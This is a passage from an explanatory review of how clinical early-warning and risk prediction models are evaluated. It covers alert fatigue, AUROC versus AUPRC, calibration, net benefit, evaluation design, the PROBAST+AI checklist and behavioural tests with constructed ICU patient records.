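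High false alert rates are common. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) cites rates of 86% to 99% for clinical monitoring systems, or 6 to 99 false alerts for each true one. In interviews for the *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, hospital clinicians said sepsis alerts were rarely accurate and rarely told them anything new. The second complaint fits the evidence that some sepsis models respond to clinicians' own orders.

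Much of the numerical evidence comes from drug alerts, which appear when a doctor prescribes. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. One hospital averaged 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew and redesigned the system, which cut alerts by 75%. Drug alerts interrupt a specific decision, so these rates may not apply to warnings about deterioration.

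A user who overrides an alert has not necessarily ignored it, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Users overrode 59.6% of its 1,243 appearances, but their most common reasons were that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These may be sensible responses, so a hospital that tracked only the override rate would overestimate alert fatigue.

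Direct evidence that more alerts reduce attention is weaker. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study in British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. The data came partly from the nurses' own reports and covered a single point in time. Nurses with more alerts may also have had sicker patients and less time.

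*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reports that staff blamed alert fatigue on poor timing, time pressure and alerts that did not fit their role, as well as on the number of alerts. Staff tended to dismiss alerts that appeared as soon as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. Sending an alert to the right person at a better moment could therefore reduce fatigue without changing the model.

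If attention does fall as alerts increase, the harm of a false alert includes making staff less likely to respond to the next true one, and C rises with the number of alerts. In the cohort, lowering the threshold from 5% to 2% raises alerts from 500 to 2,000 and flagged events from 100 to 160. Suppose staff respond to 90% of alerts at the higher threshold but 50% at the lower one. They would then act on 90 events at the higher threshold and 80 at the lower one, so lowering the threshold would help fewer patients.

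## Measuring performance when events are rare

A hospital choosing a model has to rely largely on published performance measures. When events are rare, two reasonable measures can rank models in opposite orders, and the same model can score well or badly depending on how researchers set up the test.

### Measures at one alert threshold

The confusion matrix for the cohort of 10,000 admissions has 160 true positives (TP), 980 false positives (FP), 40 false negatives (FN) and 8,820 true negatives (TN). In the table, n is the number of patients and t is the alert threshold, here assumed to be a predicted risk of 10%.

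| Measure | Formula | Value in the cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 14% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / n | 89.8% |
| F1 | 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN) | 0.24 |
| Net benefit | TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t) | 0.005 |

Many researchers prefer F1 to accuracy because a model that never alerts has an F1 of zero. However, F1 leaves out the true negatives, and its value depends on which outcome counts as positive. If the task were to find the patients without the event, the same decisions would give an F1 of 0.95.

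Net benefit weights false alerts by the harm that the threshold implies. At a threshold t of 10%, the weight t/(1 − t) is 1/9, so nine false alerts cancel out one true alert. The 980 false alerts cancel out 109 of the 160 true ones, and dividing the remaining 51 by 10,000 patients gives a net benefit of 0.005. Alerting on everyone would score −0.089 and alerting on no one would score 0, so the model is better than either policy. The highest possible score is 0.02, the prevalence.

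A decision curve plots a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the net benefit of alerting on everyone and on no one. This helps when clinicians disagree about the threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, which estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40% for choosing more extensive surgery, and ADNEX had a higher net benefit than either policy across that range.

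Van Calster and colleagues judged 32 performance measures by two criteria. First, a measure should be proper, meaning that, on average, no set of wrong risk estimates can score better than the true risks. Second, it should either describe purely statistical performance or weigh the harms of errors explicitly. Seventeen met both criteria, 14 met one, and only F1 met neither. The final version appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*.

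A model with wrong risk estimates can score better than one with correct estimates, as the cohort's three risk groups show. Suppose a hospital sets its risk threshold at 2%. One model gives every group its true risk (0.5%, 4% or 20%), while another gives the middle group 1% instead of 4%.

| Model | Alerts | Events found | Accuracy | F1 | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risks | 2,000 | 160 | 81% | 0.15 | 0.012 |
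| Middle group too low | 500 | 100 | 95% | 0.29 | 0.009 |

Accuracy and F1 are both higher for the model whose predicted risks are wrong. A 2% threshold means the hospital would accept 49 false alerts to catch one more event, and only net benefit accounts for this trade-off.

### Measures of ranking

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (1 − specificity) at every possible threshold. AUROC is the area under this curve, and it is 0.84 for the three risk groups.

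The precision-recall curve plots positive predictive value against sensitivity. Researchers usually estimate the area under it, AUPRC, by the average precision:

AUPRC ≈ Σ (S(k) − S(k−1)) × PPV(k)

where S(k) and PPV(k) are the sensitivity and positive predictive value after lowering the threshold for the kth time. The highest-risk group contains half of the events at a positive predictive value of 20%. Adding the middle group finds another 30% of events and lowers the value to 8%, and adding everyone else finds the last 20% and lowers it to 2%. The sum is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.13. A program that breaks ties within groups at random would get about 0.14, so results from different software can differ slightly.

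AUPRC values from datasets with different prevalences are not comparable, because the chance level of AUPRC equals the prevalence. In the cohort, the chance level is 0.02, and an AUPRC of 0.13 is more than six times that. For deaths in the MIMIC-IV intensive care stays, where the prevalence is 11.6%, the same value would be barely better than chance.

Both areas depend only on the order of the scores, so neither can reveal poor calibration.

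### Calibration and the Brier score

The simplest check of calibration divides the number of events by the number the model predicted. This ratio was 1.23 for ADNEX in a study of 894 women, so there were 23% more cancers than predicted. The predicted risks were too low overall (calibration intercept 0.81), but their spread was about right (slope 0.93).

A model can have a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 and still misestimate risk in part of its range. A calibration curve can show these errors by plotting observed frequency against predicted risk. Many researchers draw it by sorting patients into ten equal groups by predicted risk, which works poorly when high risks are rare. In the cohort, the top tenth would combine 500 patients at 20% with 500 at 4%, and the plot would show a single point at 12%. A smoothed curve avoids this grouping, but it needs enough events near the alert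 threshold to be reliable there.

The expected calibration error reduces the calibration curve to one number, the average gap between predicted and observed risk. Suppose a model predicted a 40% risk for the 500 highest-risk patients out of 10,000, when their true risk was 20%, and was right about everyone else. The error would be only 1 percentage point, even though the patients most likely to trigger an alert were given twice their true risk.

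The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, covers both ranking and calibration. Giving everyone the average risk π scores π × (1 − π), which is 0.0196 in the cohort. The correct risks for the three groups score 0.0177. That looks like a tiny improvement, but any score is small when events are rare. The scaled Brier score makes the comparison clearer:

scaled Brier score = 1 − Brier score / (π × (1 − π))

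The scaled Brier score is 0 for the constant prediction, 1 for a perfect one and 0.09 for the three risk groups. Log loss and both versions of the Brier score are strictly proper, so only the true risks achieve the best expected score. This makes them useful for comparing models on the same patients, though a value such as 0.0177 means little to a clinician.

Researchers report these measures much less often than AUROC. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* covered 33 systematic reviews of prognostic and early warning models and found that they rarely addressed calibration or the value of decisions.

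### The dispute over AUPRC

Many researchers argue that AUROC overstates performance when events are rare and that AUPRC should replace it. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) explains that the denominator of the false positive rate includes all patients without the event, so the rate can be low even when there are many false alerts. In the cohort, a false positive rate of 10% means 980 false alerts for 160 true ones. A systematic review, *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, recommends AUPRC for this reason.

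In *Machine Learning Models for Prediction of Maternal Hemorrhage and Transfusion*, all the models for use during labour had an AUROC above 0.80, but only about 3% of the women had the outcome, and the best model's positive predictive value was about 13%. The paper describes it as "misleading" to conclude that such models discriminate adequately, and describes AUPRC, which ranged from 0.16 to 0.21, as more realistic.

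A simpler remedy for anyone worried that AUROC conceals false alerts is to report the number needed to evaluate (1 / PPV) alongside it. Pinker (2018), in *Reporting accuracy of rare event classifiers*, questioned what an AUROC of 95% for predicting death meant clinically in a well-known deep learning study. In *Reply* (2018), Rajkomar, Dai and colleagues pointed out that they had also reported the number needed to evaluate, which is about 7 patients per event found in the cohort.

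McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, examined which model each measure favours. They wrote both areas in the same form:

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

Here t is the score of a random patient with the event, E is the average over such patients, and FPR(t) is the share of patients without the event who score above t. P(score > t) is the share of all patients who score above t. This share is small near the top of the ranking, so dividing by it gives false positives there more weight.

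The effect is easiest to see when a patient without the event ranks just above a patient with it. Swapping the two corrects one mistake. If there are n₁ patients with the event and n₀ without it, the swap raises AUROC by

1 / (n₁ × n₀)

wherever it happens, which is about 0.0000005 in the cohort. If the two patients are at ranks k and k + 1, and j events have occurred by rank k + 1, the same swap raises AUPRC by

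j / (n₁ × k × (k + 1))

At ranks 1 and 2, the gain is 0.0025. At ranks 1,000 and 1,001, with 120 events so far, it is about 0.0000006, roughly 4,000 times smaller. McDermott and colleagues state that a mistake higher in the ranking always matters more to AUPRC. Under the formula, exceptions can occur if events become more concentrated further down the list, but that would be unusual for a useful model.

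This weighting can favour groups with more events, because patients in those groups tend to have the highest scores. McDermott and colleagues prove that if the predicted risks are calibrated in one of two groups, and the prevalence of events in that group falls towards zero, the correction that most improves AUPRC will almost certainly involve only patients from the other group. A hospital that used AUPRC to choose a model for both intensive care and the wards might therefore get one that had improved mainly in intensive care.

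They also simulated selecting a model for two groups, with prevalences of 5% and 1%. At each of 25 steps, they generated 15 slightly reordered rankings and kept the best. Choosing by AUPRC improved the ranking within the 5% group but worsened it within the 1% group, while choosing by AUROC improved both. With 100 patients per group, the 1% group would have had only about one event, so the size of the effect in this simulation is weak evidence of its size in real hospitals.

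Tests with XGBoost on four real datasets gave mixed results when the groups had similar prevalence. The bias towards the group with more events grew as the gap in prevalence widened.

McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better than AUROC under class imbalance, 167 of which cited nothing to support it. Van Calster and colleagues agree with their criticism of this claim and write that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". They argue that rarity alone is no reason to change the measure, because how much each error matters depends on the decision being made rather than on the proportion of patients who have the event. They also object that AUPRC has no clear interpretation, varies with prevalence and ignores true negatives.

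The number of true negatives can be calculated from sensitivity and positive predictive value if the number of patients and the prevalence are known. This weakens the objection that the precision-recall curve ignores true negatives. Each point on that curve corresponds to a point on the ROC curve (Beam, 2023, *Resolving power*). The areas under the two curves summarise the same decisions but weight them differently.

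Defenders of AUPRC can argue that its weighting suits a hospital with limited staff. Beam points out that the highest-ranked patients matter most when a health system can intervene only on its sickest patients. AUROC gives mistakes among thousands of patients who would never trigger an alert the same weight as mistakes among the highest-ranked. Suppose the hospital extends the three-group model to 10,000 day-surgery patients, all without the event and all ranked below everyone else. The alerts don't change and AUPRC stays at 0.13, but AUROC rises from 0.84 to 0.92. This is a good reason not to read a high AUROC as a sign of useful alerts. It matters less for comparing models on the same patients, because both AUROCs would rise.

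Beam also simulated how well each measure distinguishes models of similar quality, given random variation in the test data. AUROC was generally better, but AUPRC was better for strong models and rare outcomes. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports both, using AUROC to assess the overall ranking and AUPRC to assess the patients ranked highest. McDermott and colleagues accept AUPRC when false positives are much worse than missed events and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests. They recommend AUROC when missed events are very harmful, because thresholds will then be low.

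Early warning fits neither description neatly, since missed events are harmful but staff can answer only so many alerts. Suppose a second model for the cohort is also perfectly calibrated but has fewer events in its top group and more in the middle.

| | Three-group model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Events among the 500 highest-ranked patients | 100 | 60 |
| Events among the next 1,500 | 60 | 120 |
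| Events among the other 8,000 | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| AUPRC | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.0056 | 0.0011 |
| Net benefit at a 5% threshold | 0.0079 | 0.0084 |
| Net benefit at a 2% threshold | 0.0122 | 0.0143 |

The three-group model finds 40 more events if staff can check 500 patients, consistent with its higher AUPRC, but the second model finds 20 more if they can check 2,000, consistent with its higher AUROC. The choice between AUROC and AUPRC matters mainly to researchers who don't know how many patients staff can check or what threshold they will use. A hospital that knows its capacity can compare the models' sensitivity at that number of alerts, and one that knows its threshold can compare their net benefit.

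### Scoring predictions or patients

How researchers turn a long hospital stay into test cases can change a result as much as the choice of model. Epic's updated sepsis model, for example, had a much higher AUROC per hospitalisation than per prediction in the same Boston-area hospitals. *Early warning score validation methodologies and performance metrics* (Fang, Lim and Balakrishnan, 2020) suggests that such differences in method may explain why reviews of early warning scores disagree.

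*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) compares three evaluation methods using a convolutional network trained on MIMIC-IV and 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin. Sepsis occurred in 10.3% of the Berlin stays.

- Fixed horizon: one prediction per patient, made six hours before sepsis.
- Peak score: the highest prediction for each patient before sepsis.
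- Continuous: every hourly prediction, which counts as positive if sepsis begins within six hours.

In Berlin, AUROC was 0.61 with the fixed horizon and 0.67 with continuous scoring. The peak score gave a result similar to continuous scoring. On MIMIC-IV, continuous scoring gave an AUROC of 0.84.

A patient without sepsis has no onset time, so researchers must also choose where to end that patient's record. They can use the whole stay, or match the patient with one who had sepsis and cut the record at the same number of hours after admission. On MIMIC-IV, matching lowered AUROC by 0.14 with the fixed horizon and by 0.06 with continuous scoring. Without matching, the fixed-horizon test compares patients about to develop sepsis with patients about to leave intensive care, who are easy to tell apart.

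Matching instead raised the peak score's AUROC, by 0.04 on MIMIC-IV and 0.08 in Berlin. This supports the suspicion that long stays without sepsis, which have more chances to produce a high peak score, helped push the old Epic model's AUROC below 0.5 at Michigan.

The study favours continuous scoring without matching because a live system also monitors patients until they leave. This does reflect how wards work, but the easily classified hours before discharge still raise AUROC, just as the day-surgery patients do. Alarm rates measure performance more directly. At 80% sensitivity and with a 4-hour silence after each alarm, patients without sepsis had 0.06 alarms an hour on MIMIC-IV and 0.14 in Berlin. The Berlin rate is about one false alarm per patient every seven hours, while the silencing rule allows at most about one every four.

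### Choosing the test data

With a random split, researchers test on a random share of patients, who were treated in the same years and under the same working habits as the training patients. With a temporal split, they train on earlier years and test on later ones, which also shows how well the model performs after changes such as a new rule for ordering lactate. In either case, researchers should split the data by patient rather than by stay, so that one patient's stays don't end up in both the training and test sets. The 40,132 Berlin stays, for example, came from only 36,872 patients.

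The test data should also keep the true prevalence. If researchers tested the three-group model on the 200 patients with the event and a random 200 without it, AUROC would still be about 0.84, but AUPRC would rise from 0.13 to about 0.81. Balancing the test data this way can affect which method appears best, according to *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), a study of methods that predict missing connections in networks. Researchers who need a smaller test set can keep a sample of the patients without the event and weight each one more heavily in the calculations.

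External validation tests a model at hospitals that supplied none of its training data. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 (14.7%) included external validation. AUROC was 0.037 lower on average at the new hospitals. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the studies and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%, perhaps because some hospitals have patients who are easier to rank by risk.

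Even these results cover a narrow range of hospitals, because 83% of the externally validated studies used MIMIC, eICU or both. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, found that 27 of 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care included external validation, but only three provided prospective evidence.

Pooling studies does not remove differences in their design. In *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, models that predicted sepsis more than four hours ahead had a pooled AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.894 for models that predicted it up to four hours ahead. Sepsis is probably not easier to predict further ahead, and the difference may arise because the studies defined their prediction windows differently. The 95% prediction interval for the longer warnings was 0.685 to 0.986, so a new study could plausibly find anything from modest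 to near-perfect discrimination.

A model can keep good discrimination or calibration after a hospital starts using it and still harm patients, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show. For example, if doctors withhold treatment from patients the model predicts will die, more of those patients will die, which makes the predictions look accurate.

### Uncertainty with few events

The precision of most of these measures depends mainly on the number of events. When patients without the event greatly outnumber those with it, a standard approximation for an AUROC of A is

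standard error ≈ √((2A² / (1 + A) − A²) / number of events)

An AUROC of 0.84 measured on the whole cohort, which has 200 events, has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.81 to 0.87. If researchers keep a fifth of the patients for testing, the test set has 40 events and the interval widens to about 0.76 to 0.92. Adding thousands more patients without the event would barely narrow it. A sensitivity of 80% measured on 40 events has an interval of about 68% to 92%.

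AUPRC can be especially unstable because it depends heavily on the top of the ranking. With 40 events, swapping the two highest-ranked patients can change it by 0.0125, which is larger than many published differences between models.

Van Calster and colleagues cite early advice to test on at least 100 to 200 events, and note that comparing the calibration of two models often requires more events. Testing both models on the same patients gives a more precise estimate of the difference, since chance variation in the patients affects both. Researchers can estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the test data at random many times and recalculating the measure each time. They should redraw whole patients rather than single predictions.

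### What PROBAST+AI asks for

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for judging studies of prediction models that use regression or machine learning. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering the patients and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. Reviewers use the answers to rate both their concern about the quality of development and the risk of bias in the evaluation as low, high or unclear.

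Several questions address problems that are common in early warning research:

- Were the predictors available at the time when staff would use the model?
- Did researchers assess the outcome without using the predictors?
- If they corrected for class imbalance in training, did they recalibrate the model?
- Did they test it on data without such a correction?
- Did they prevent leakage between the training and test data?
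- Was the sample large enough?
- Did they assess performance appropriately, for example with calibration, discrimination and net benefit?

Many sepsis studies would have trouble with the question about the outcome because their labels and inputs overlap. One "no" does not automatically mean a high risk of bias, so reviewers still have to judge how much it matters.

The checklist distinguishes flaws in a model from flaws in its evaluation. A well-designed evaluation can reliably show that a poorly built model performs badly, and a good model can look better or worse than it is if the evaluation is flawed. Moons and colleagues also distinguish bias from imprecision. For example, an evaluation with 40 events may be unbiased but too imprecise to support a decision.

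None of the 34 questions directly covers whether researchers counted patients or predictions, or how long the system waited after an alert before it could send another. A study could therefore be rated as having a low risk of bias while reporting only the positive predictive value per patient, which can be several times the value per prediction.

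## Tests with constructed critically ill patients

A model can do well in an ordinary test and still fail on dangerous conditions that few of the test patients have. Pias (2025), in *Methodologies for Systematic Evaluation and Targeted Mitigation of Deficiencies*, tested models that predict death in hospital on about 3,200 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III. Only two of those patients had critically low blood glucose, and 29 had critically slow breathing. A model that did not respond to low glucose at all would have almost the same AUROC.

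Researchers can get around this shortage by altering real records. They take the record of a patient with normal readings, change the glucose to a dangerous level, leave everything else alone and compare the two predicted risks. A model is responsive if its predicted risk rises when the readings become dangerous. Software engineers call this kind of check behavioural testing.

### Building the cases

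In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) applied the method to models that predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care data. They trained the models separately on 21,139 MIMIC-III stays, 13.2% of which ended in death, and 30,681 eICU stays, 11.5% of which did. The main comparison covered logistic regression, an LSTM and a channel-wise LSTM, which processes each variable separately before combining them. The alert threshold was a predicted risk of 22%.

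The researchers started from five "seed" records of patients who survived and whose vital signs were meant to be healthy. In some cases, they replaced one vital sign's 48 hourly values with values scattered around a chosen level, and varied that level in steps across the range in the dataset. In others, they changed two or six vital signs at once, or the patient's level of consciousness. This produced 177,495 cases in total.

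They made 12 more cases, from three other seeds, by gradient ascent. The gradient shows which small change to the record would increase the LSTM's loss fastest, and the program repeats the step

new record = old record + step size × gradient of the loss

The seed patient survived, so increasing the loss raises the predicted risk. Each step makes the record more abnormal until it approaches the alert threshold. In nine of these cases, one vital sign worsens over the 48 hours, and in three cases, three vital signs worsen.

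Every case also needed a correct answer. The researchers took dangerous ranges from the medical literature and labeled any case "death" if its readings stayed in such a range. Two doctors estimated the risk of death for 18 cases, including all 12 made by gradient ascent.

### Results

Logistic regression classified 37.7% of the single-vital cases correctly, the LSTM 37.8% and the channel-wise LSTM 22.4%. These averages include cases in which the altered vital sign was not yet in a dangerous range, so the correct response was no alert. The table compares the results in Pias with the score of a model that never alerts, which can be calculated from the ranges.

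| Altered vital sign | Never alerting | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate | 13% | 59% | 65% | 13% |
| Temperature | 23% | 46% | 59% | 23% |
| Diastolic pressure | 24% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Oxygen saturation | 11% | 39% | 11% | 11% |
| Systolic pressure | 25% | 25% | 35% | 30% |
| Glucose | 34% | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| Average | 22% | 38% | 38% | 22% |

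For glucose and diastolic pressure, all three models did no better than a model that never alerts. With no false alerts allowed in the safe ranges, logistic regression and the LSTM detected only about a fifth of the dangerous cases, averaged over the six vital signs, and the channel-wise LSTM detected about 1%. Most of the models' risk curves were flat or rose at only one end of the range. The LSTM's curve for systolic pressure was the exception, with higher risks for both very low and very high values.

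The ranking of the models changed when six vital signs were abnormal. The channel-wise LSTM classified 69.3% of the patients correctly, the LSTM 45.7% and logistic regression 6.2%. All three did better when the six values were dangerously low than when they were dangerously high. Logistic regression lowered the predicted risk of every patient whose six vital signs moved into the high range. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, so it cannot raise the risk at both ends of a range, and most of its weights were negative.

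The Glasgow Coma Scale adds up scores for a patient's eye, verbal and motor responses, from 3 (deep coma) to 15 (fully alert). The channel-wise LSTM gave a 1% risk of death to a patient scoring 10, and 58% to one scoring 12 who differed only in having a better motor response. This ranking is wrong whether or not either patient would have died. However, the first patient talks normally but doesn't move at all, which must be very unusual. Logistic regression did well here, giving all severe cases a risk of at least 30%.

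The LSTM alerted for eight of the 12 gradient-ascent cases, and the other two models alerted for four each. The comparison favours the LSTM because its own gradient produced the cases. The single-vital cases it caught had average predicted risks of 22% to 23%, barely enough for an alert.

A transformer responded better than the LSTM to fast breathing, high systolic pressure and low temperature. It still missed very slow breathing and high fever, and its predicted risks fluctuated widely when it was trained on eICU. A random forest responded to most vital signs but not to fast breathing, while XGBoost hardly responded to any of them.

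Pias and colleagues also retrained the LSTM with SMOTE, with the related method AdaSyn and with class weights. AdaSyn improved the response to high systolic pressure, and weighting slightly improved the eICU model's response to low systolic pressure, but other responses stayed the same or got worse. They argue that these methods can only reuse the deaths already in the training data, few of which involve extreme readings. They also recalibrated each model and chose a new threshold for it, which would cancel any general rise in predicted risk.

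### How realistic the cases are

Virginia Tech's *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* (2025) reported that current models would miss 66% of critical injuries in hospitals, and Axios' *AI failed to detect critical health conditions* (2025) also led with that figure. But the figure comes from constructed cases, which were not chosen to match how often each condition occurs in a hospital.

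The number of cases also makes the results look more precise than they are. Nearly all of the 177,507 cases come from five patients, and a different five might have given quite different results.

Most of the single-vital cases are also physiologically odd. An oxygen saturation of 40% for two days would affect the heart rate, blood pressure and consciousness, and staff would put the patient on a ventilator. In the altered record, everything else stays normal. A model might reasonably treat such a reading as the result of a loose sensor, especially since MIMIC contains uncleaned errors.

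Pias and colleagues measured how far the cases lie from the training data with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance values would have to move to turn one distribution into another. It was 33.4 for the multi-vital cases and 12.4 for the ordinary test set. A distance of 12.4 is surprisingly large for two samples of the same population, so a few extreme values may dominate both figures, but the models clearly had to extrapolate to the multi-vital cases.

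The "death" labels are harder to defend, because intensive care exists to stop abnormal vital signs from ending in death. Pulick and colleagues cite evidence that early treatment of deteriorating patients is associated with better outcomes. In the real test set, the rates in Pias imply that about 87 of 375 patients with critically fast breathing (23%) died. The rule for diastolic pressure is particularly doubtful, because it counts anything up to 60 mmHg as critical. Survivors in MIMIC-III averaged 61.6 mmHg, and three of the five supposedly healthy seeds averaged about 55 to 56, so by the study's own rule those three should have been labeled "death" before they were altered.

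However, an alert can be right even if the patient is likely to survive. In one gradient-ascent case with a falling temperature, the doctors estimated the risk of death at 40% and 30%. The label "death" overstates that risk, but both estimates are above the 22% threshold.

Pias and colleagues accept that poor results were to be expected so far from the training data, but argue that the failures are still unacceptable because real patients could have these conditions. Their argument is strongest for the cases that the doctors reviewed. One case had a systolic pressure of 52, a heart rate of 21, a glucose of 22 mg/dl and an oxygen saturation of 34%. The doctors estimated the risk of death at 75% and 95%, while the LSTM estimated it at 8%. No plausible argument about labels can justify such a low estimate, although staff would hardly need an alert for a patient this ill.

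Results for real patients with extreme readings are less alarming. An LSTM similar to the one in the main study flagged 66% of the deaths among patients with critically fast breathing, compared with 54% among those with a normal respiratory rate. The patients with fast breathing probably had other abnormal readings that the model could use. The constructed cases therefore seem most relevant when a patient is starting to deteriorate and perhaps only one vital sign has changed.

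Tests could be more realistic if all the values in a record changed together. *InterGenEHR+* (2026) generates complete patient trajectories from conditions that a clinician requests, which might avoid odd combinations of values. But a generator trained on hospital records also has few examples of extreme patients to learn from, so doctors would need to check its output. *Generating synthetic electronic health record data using agent-based models* (2026) instead simulates an emergency department during a mass casualty incident, with more arrivals, fewer staff and slower laboratories. Under these conditions, models that predict long stays missed 1 to 5 more long-stay patients per 100 visits.

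### Steady scores and responsive scores

Hospitals also want steady scores, and Pias and colleagues warn that enforcing steadiness could make models even less responsive. A common way to enforce it is a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the predicted risk f can change when the input x changes:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K × |x − x′|

Suppose K limits the rise in risk to 0.5 percentage points for each extra breath per minute. If a patient's respiratory rate goes from 16 to 36 and nothing else changes, the risk can rise by at most 10 points. A patient who started at 5% would reach at most 15%, too low to trigger an alert at a threshold of 22%. An alert would require a K of at least 0.85 points for each extra breath per minute.

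Rewarding steady predictions over time, as CAREBench does, involves the same conflict. Hardt and colleagues' smoothing penalty squares each change in risk, so before weighting, a single jump of 40 points adds 0.16, while four steps of 10 points add 0.04 in total. The penalty therefore favors models that raise the alarm slowly, although this effect may be minor in practice if the penalty's weight is small.

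Researchers can require a risk score to be both stable and sensitive if they test each property with different changes. The score should stay almost the same when a nurse repeats a pulse reading and gets 82 instead of 80, but it should rise when the pulse goes from 80 to 150.

*DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) measured stability and direction separately in eight language models that had no training on the task. The researchers made 166,731 altered versions of 1,001 admission notes from MIMIC-IV, changing one vital sign or demographic detail in each version. They counted how often changing a vital sign flipped the prediction between death and survival, and how often it moved the risk in the medically expected direction.

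With full notes, an average of 4.4% of changes flipped the prediction and 67% moved the risk in the right direction. With short notes containing only vital signs and demographic details, these figures rose to 21.9% and 88%. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the other information in a full note dilutes the effect of the vital signs. Some dilution may be justified, because a full note can contain better evidence about the patient than a single reading.

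Few flips can also be a bad sign. On the short notes, GPT-OSS-120B flipped only 1.6% of the time and had an accuracy of 93%, but 93% of the patients survived, and its F1 suggests that it predicted survival for almost everyone. On the full notes, Meditron3, a medical model, passed every check that average predicted risk rises with severity, although its probabilities barely changed. A useful test therefore has to measure the size of the response as well as its direction.

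### Adding medical knowledge

Pias tried to make models more responsive by adding a penalty to the training loss:

loss = log loss + λ × Σ (q − u(i))², where u(i) = a × z(i)² + b

Here q is the predicted risk, z(i) is the number of standard deviations between vital sign i and its ideal value, and u(i) is the risk that this distance is supposed to imply. The sum runs over the chosen vital signs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In an example with a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, a systolic pressure of 200 is four standard deviations too high, so u is 26%. The penalty pulls the prediction towards 26% from either side, so it would lower a correct warning of 70% for a patient who later dies. Pias set the curves by hand because no established formula links each vital sign to a risk of death.

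The LSTM's sensitivity on the constructed cases rose from 0% to 94% for glucose, from 8% to 97% for systolic pressure and from 18% to 83% for respiratory rate. The improvement is partly circular, because the penalty trains the model to follow the same rule that determines the labels.

The result was very different on the ordinary test set, where AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.77 and AUPRC from 0.49 to 0.27. Sensitivity rose from 58% to 65%, but positive predictive value fell from 40% to 26%. The next table shows real test patients with extreme readings. Its death counts are approximate because they were calculated from rounded rates.

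| Patients | Number | Deaths | Ordinary LSTM: sensitivity; positive predictive value | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critically high glucose | 65 | 15 | 73%; 52% | 100%; 24% |
| Critically fast breathing | 375 | 87 | 66%; 48% | 80%; 29% |
| Critically slow breathing | 29 | 3 | 67%; 25% | 100%; 20% |
| Critically low systolic pressure | 238 | 60 | 78%; 49% | 80%; 36% |

Among the patients with critically high glucose, the new model flagged all 15 who died and about 48 of the 50 who survived, so it was detecting little more than high glucose. Missing a patient in crisis may be much worse than a false alarm, as Pias argues, but lowering the ordinary LSTM's threshold would also catch more deaths, probably with fewer false alarms, because the LSTM ranks real patients much better.

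Pias also averaged XGBoost's predicted risk of sepsis with a score from simple rules about platelets, bilirubin and creatinine. With equal weights and stepped rules, sensitivity rose from 71% to 75%, but positive predictive value fell from 71% to 26%. No mixture had a higher AUROC than XGBoost alone, which reached 0.94.

A monotonic constraint is a gentler way to add knowledge. It requires that the predicted risk never falls as a chosen input rises, and leaves the size of the effect to the data. XGBoost and LightGBM both support such constraints. Since both high and low values of most vital signs are dangerous, each needs two inputs:

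amount above normal = max(0, x − upper limit)

amount below normal = max(0, lower limit − x)

If both inputs were constrained and no other input were derived from the same vital sign, a rise in temperature from 39°C to 41°C could not lower a patient's predicted risk. The prediction could still stay the same, so the constraints would not guarantee an alert.

A hospital can also apply simple rules first and keep the model unchanged. Pias and colleagues suggest using such rules to flag patients with obviously dangerous readings, though they warn that rules for time series take a lot of work to design. Hospitals that use NEWS2 already have a basic version. It assigns fixed points to vital signs, so its scores do not depend on how many patients with such readings a training set contains. Running it alongside a learned model would cover many of the single-vital failures but add some alerts.

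## Unequal errors between patient groups

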